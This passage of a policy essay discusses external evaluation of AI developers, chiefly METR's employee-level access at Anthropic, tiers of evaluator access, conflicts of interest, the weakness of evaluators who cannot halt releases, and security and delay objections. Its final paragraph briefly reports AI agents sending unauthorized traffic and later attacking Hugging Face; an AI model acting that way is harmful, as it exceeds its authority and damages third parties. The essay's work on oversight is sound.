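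METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This addresses the gap Stelling and her co-authors found well, because Anthropic could still hide a fact but would have trouble hiding that it had done so.

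Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and METR was the only evaluator at the top level when Anthropic announced them. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. Those at the bottom level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Outsiders should therefore ask what an evaluator was allowed to see and say before they rely on its approval.

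Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it, which rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the company can still pick a sympathetic evaluator, just as signatories of the White House Accord can pick sympathetic auditors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) also proposes that developers engage their own evaluators, though it asks governments and industry to set standards for them. Anthropic's trust, rather than its managers, could choose the next evaluator, which would also give the trustees their own technical adviser.

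METR's main power is to tell the public what it finds. Anthropic could still go ahead with a release after METR had warned the public about it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and his co-authors reply that bank supervisors also have secure funding, a formal way to escalate their concerns and the authority to order a bank to act. They had found no AI company that had named an outsider who could stop anything.

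Six people may also be too few. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The concern is fair, but six people who can question any employee may still learn more than a much larger team outside the company. Their reports will be more useful if they list what they didn't have time to examine.

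OpenAI has promised a similar approach. Its board could strengthen that promise by having the evaluators report serious concerns directly to directors, including those who serve only on the foundation's board. Otherwise, directors might first hear about a problem when the public does.

### Security and delay

Companies can reasonably object that giving more people this access creates more chances for someone to leak or steal a model, and nobody can reverse a leak. Anthropic also says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors. An attacker could even use a governance map to work out whom to threaten.

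The size of this risk depends on who gets access and how. If 1,000 employees already have comparable access, adding six METR staff who are no more likely to leak raises the risk by about 0.6%. Giving copies of the model to a dozen outside organizations would be much riskier, because a thief would need to break into only the least secure one. Evaluators can use company computers, as METR does, or test a model through a controlled connection without receiving a copy. Those who work with several developers could still carry secrets between competitors, so they need strict confidentiality rules that protect model designs and customer data but not embarrassing test results.

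Too little access also creates a security risk. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and evaluators might soon find it hard to check companies' claims about the loss of control over AI. A government that can't check those claims might buy an unsafe model for sensitive work.

The objection that oversight causes delay is harder to dismiss. A review can hold up a safe model that would have helped people, or a repair to a model already in use. Large developers can also afford the fixed costs of oversight more easily than small ones. And if only one company accepts a supervisor who can stop its releases, it may lose customers to less careful competitors. Rosenbacke and his co-authors would therefore have binding stops take effect only after a set number of companies had signed up, and would give companies a fast right of appeal. An exemption for urgent safety fixes would also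 help, provided companies had to report each use.

Much of the delay comes from starting late. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorized traffic from the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator who arrived a week before a release could not have traced the traffic, but one who had worked there since the start of training could have begun asking about it in May and might have finished before the launch date was set.
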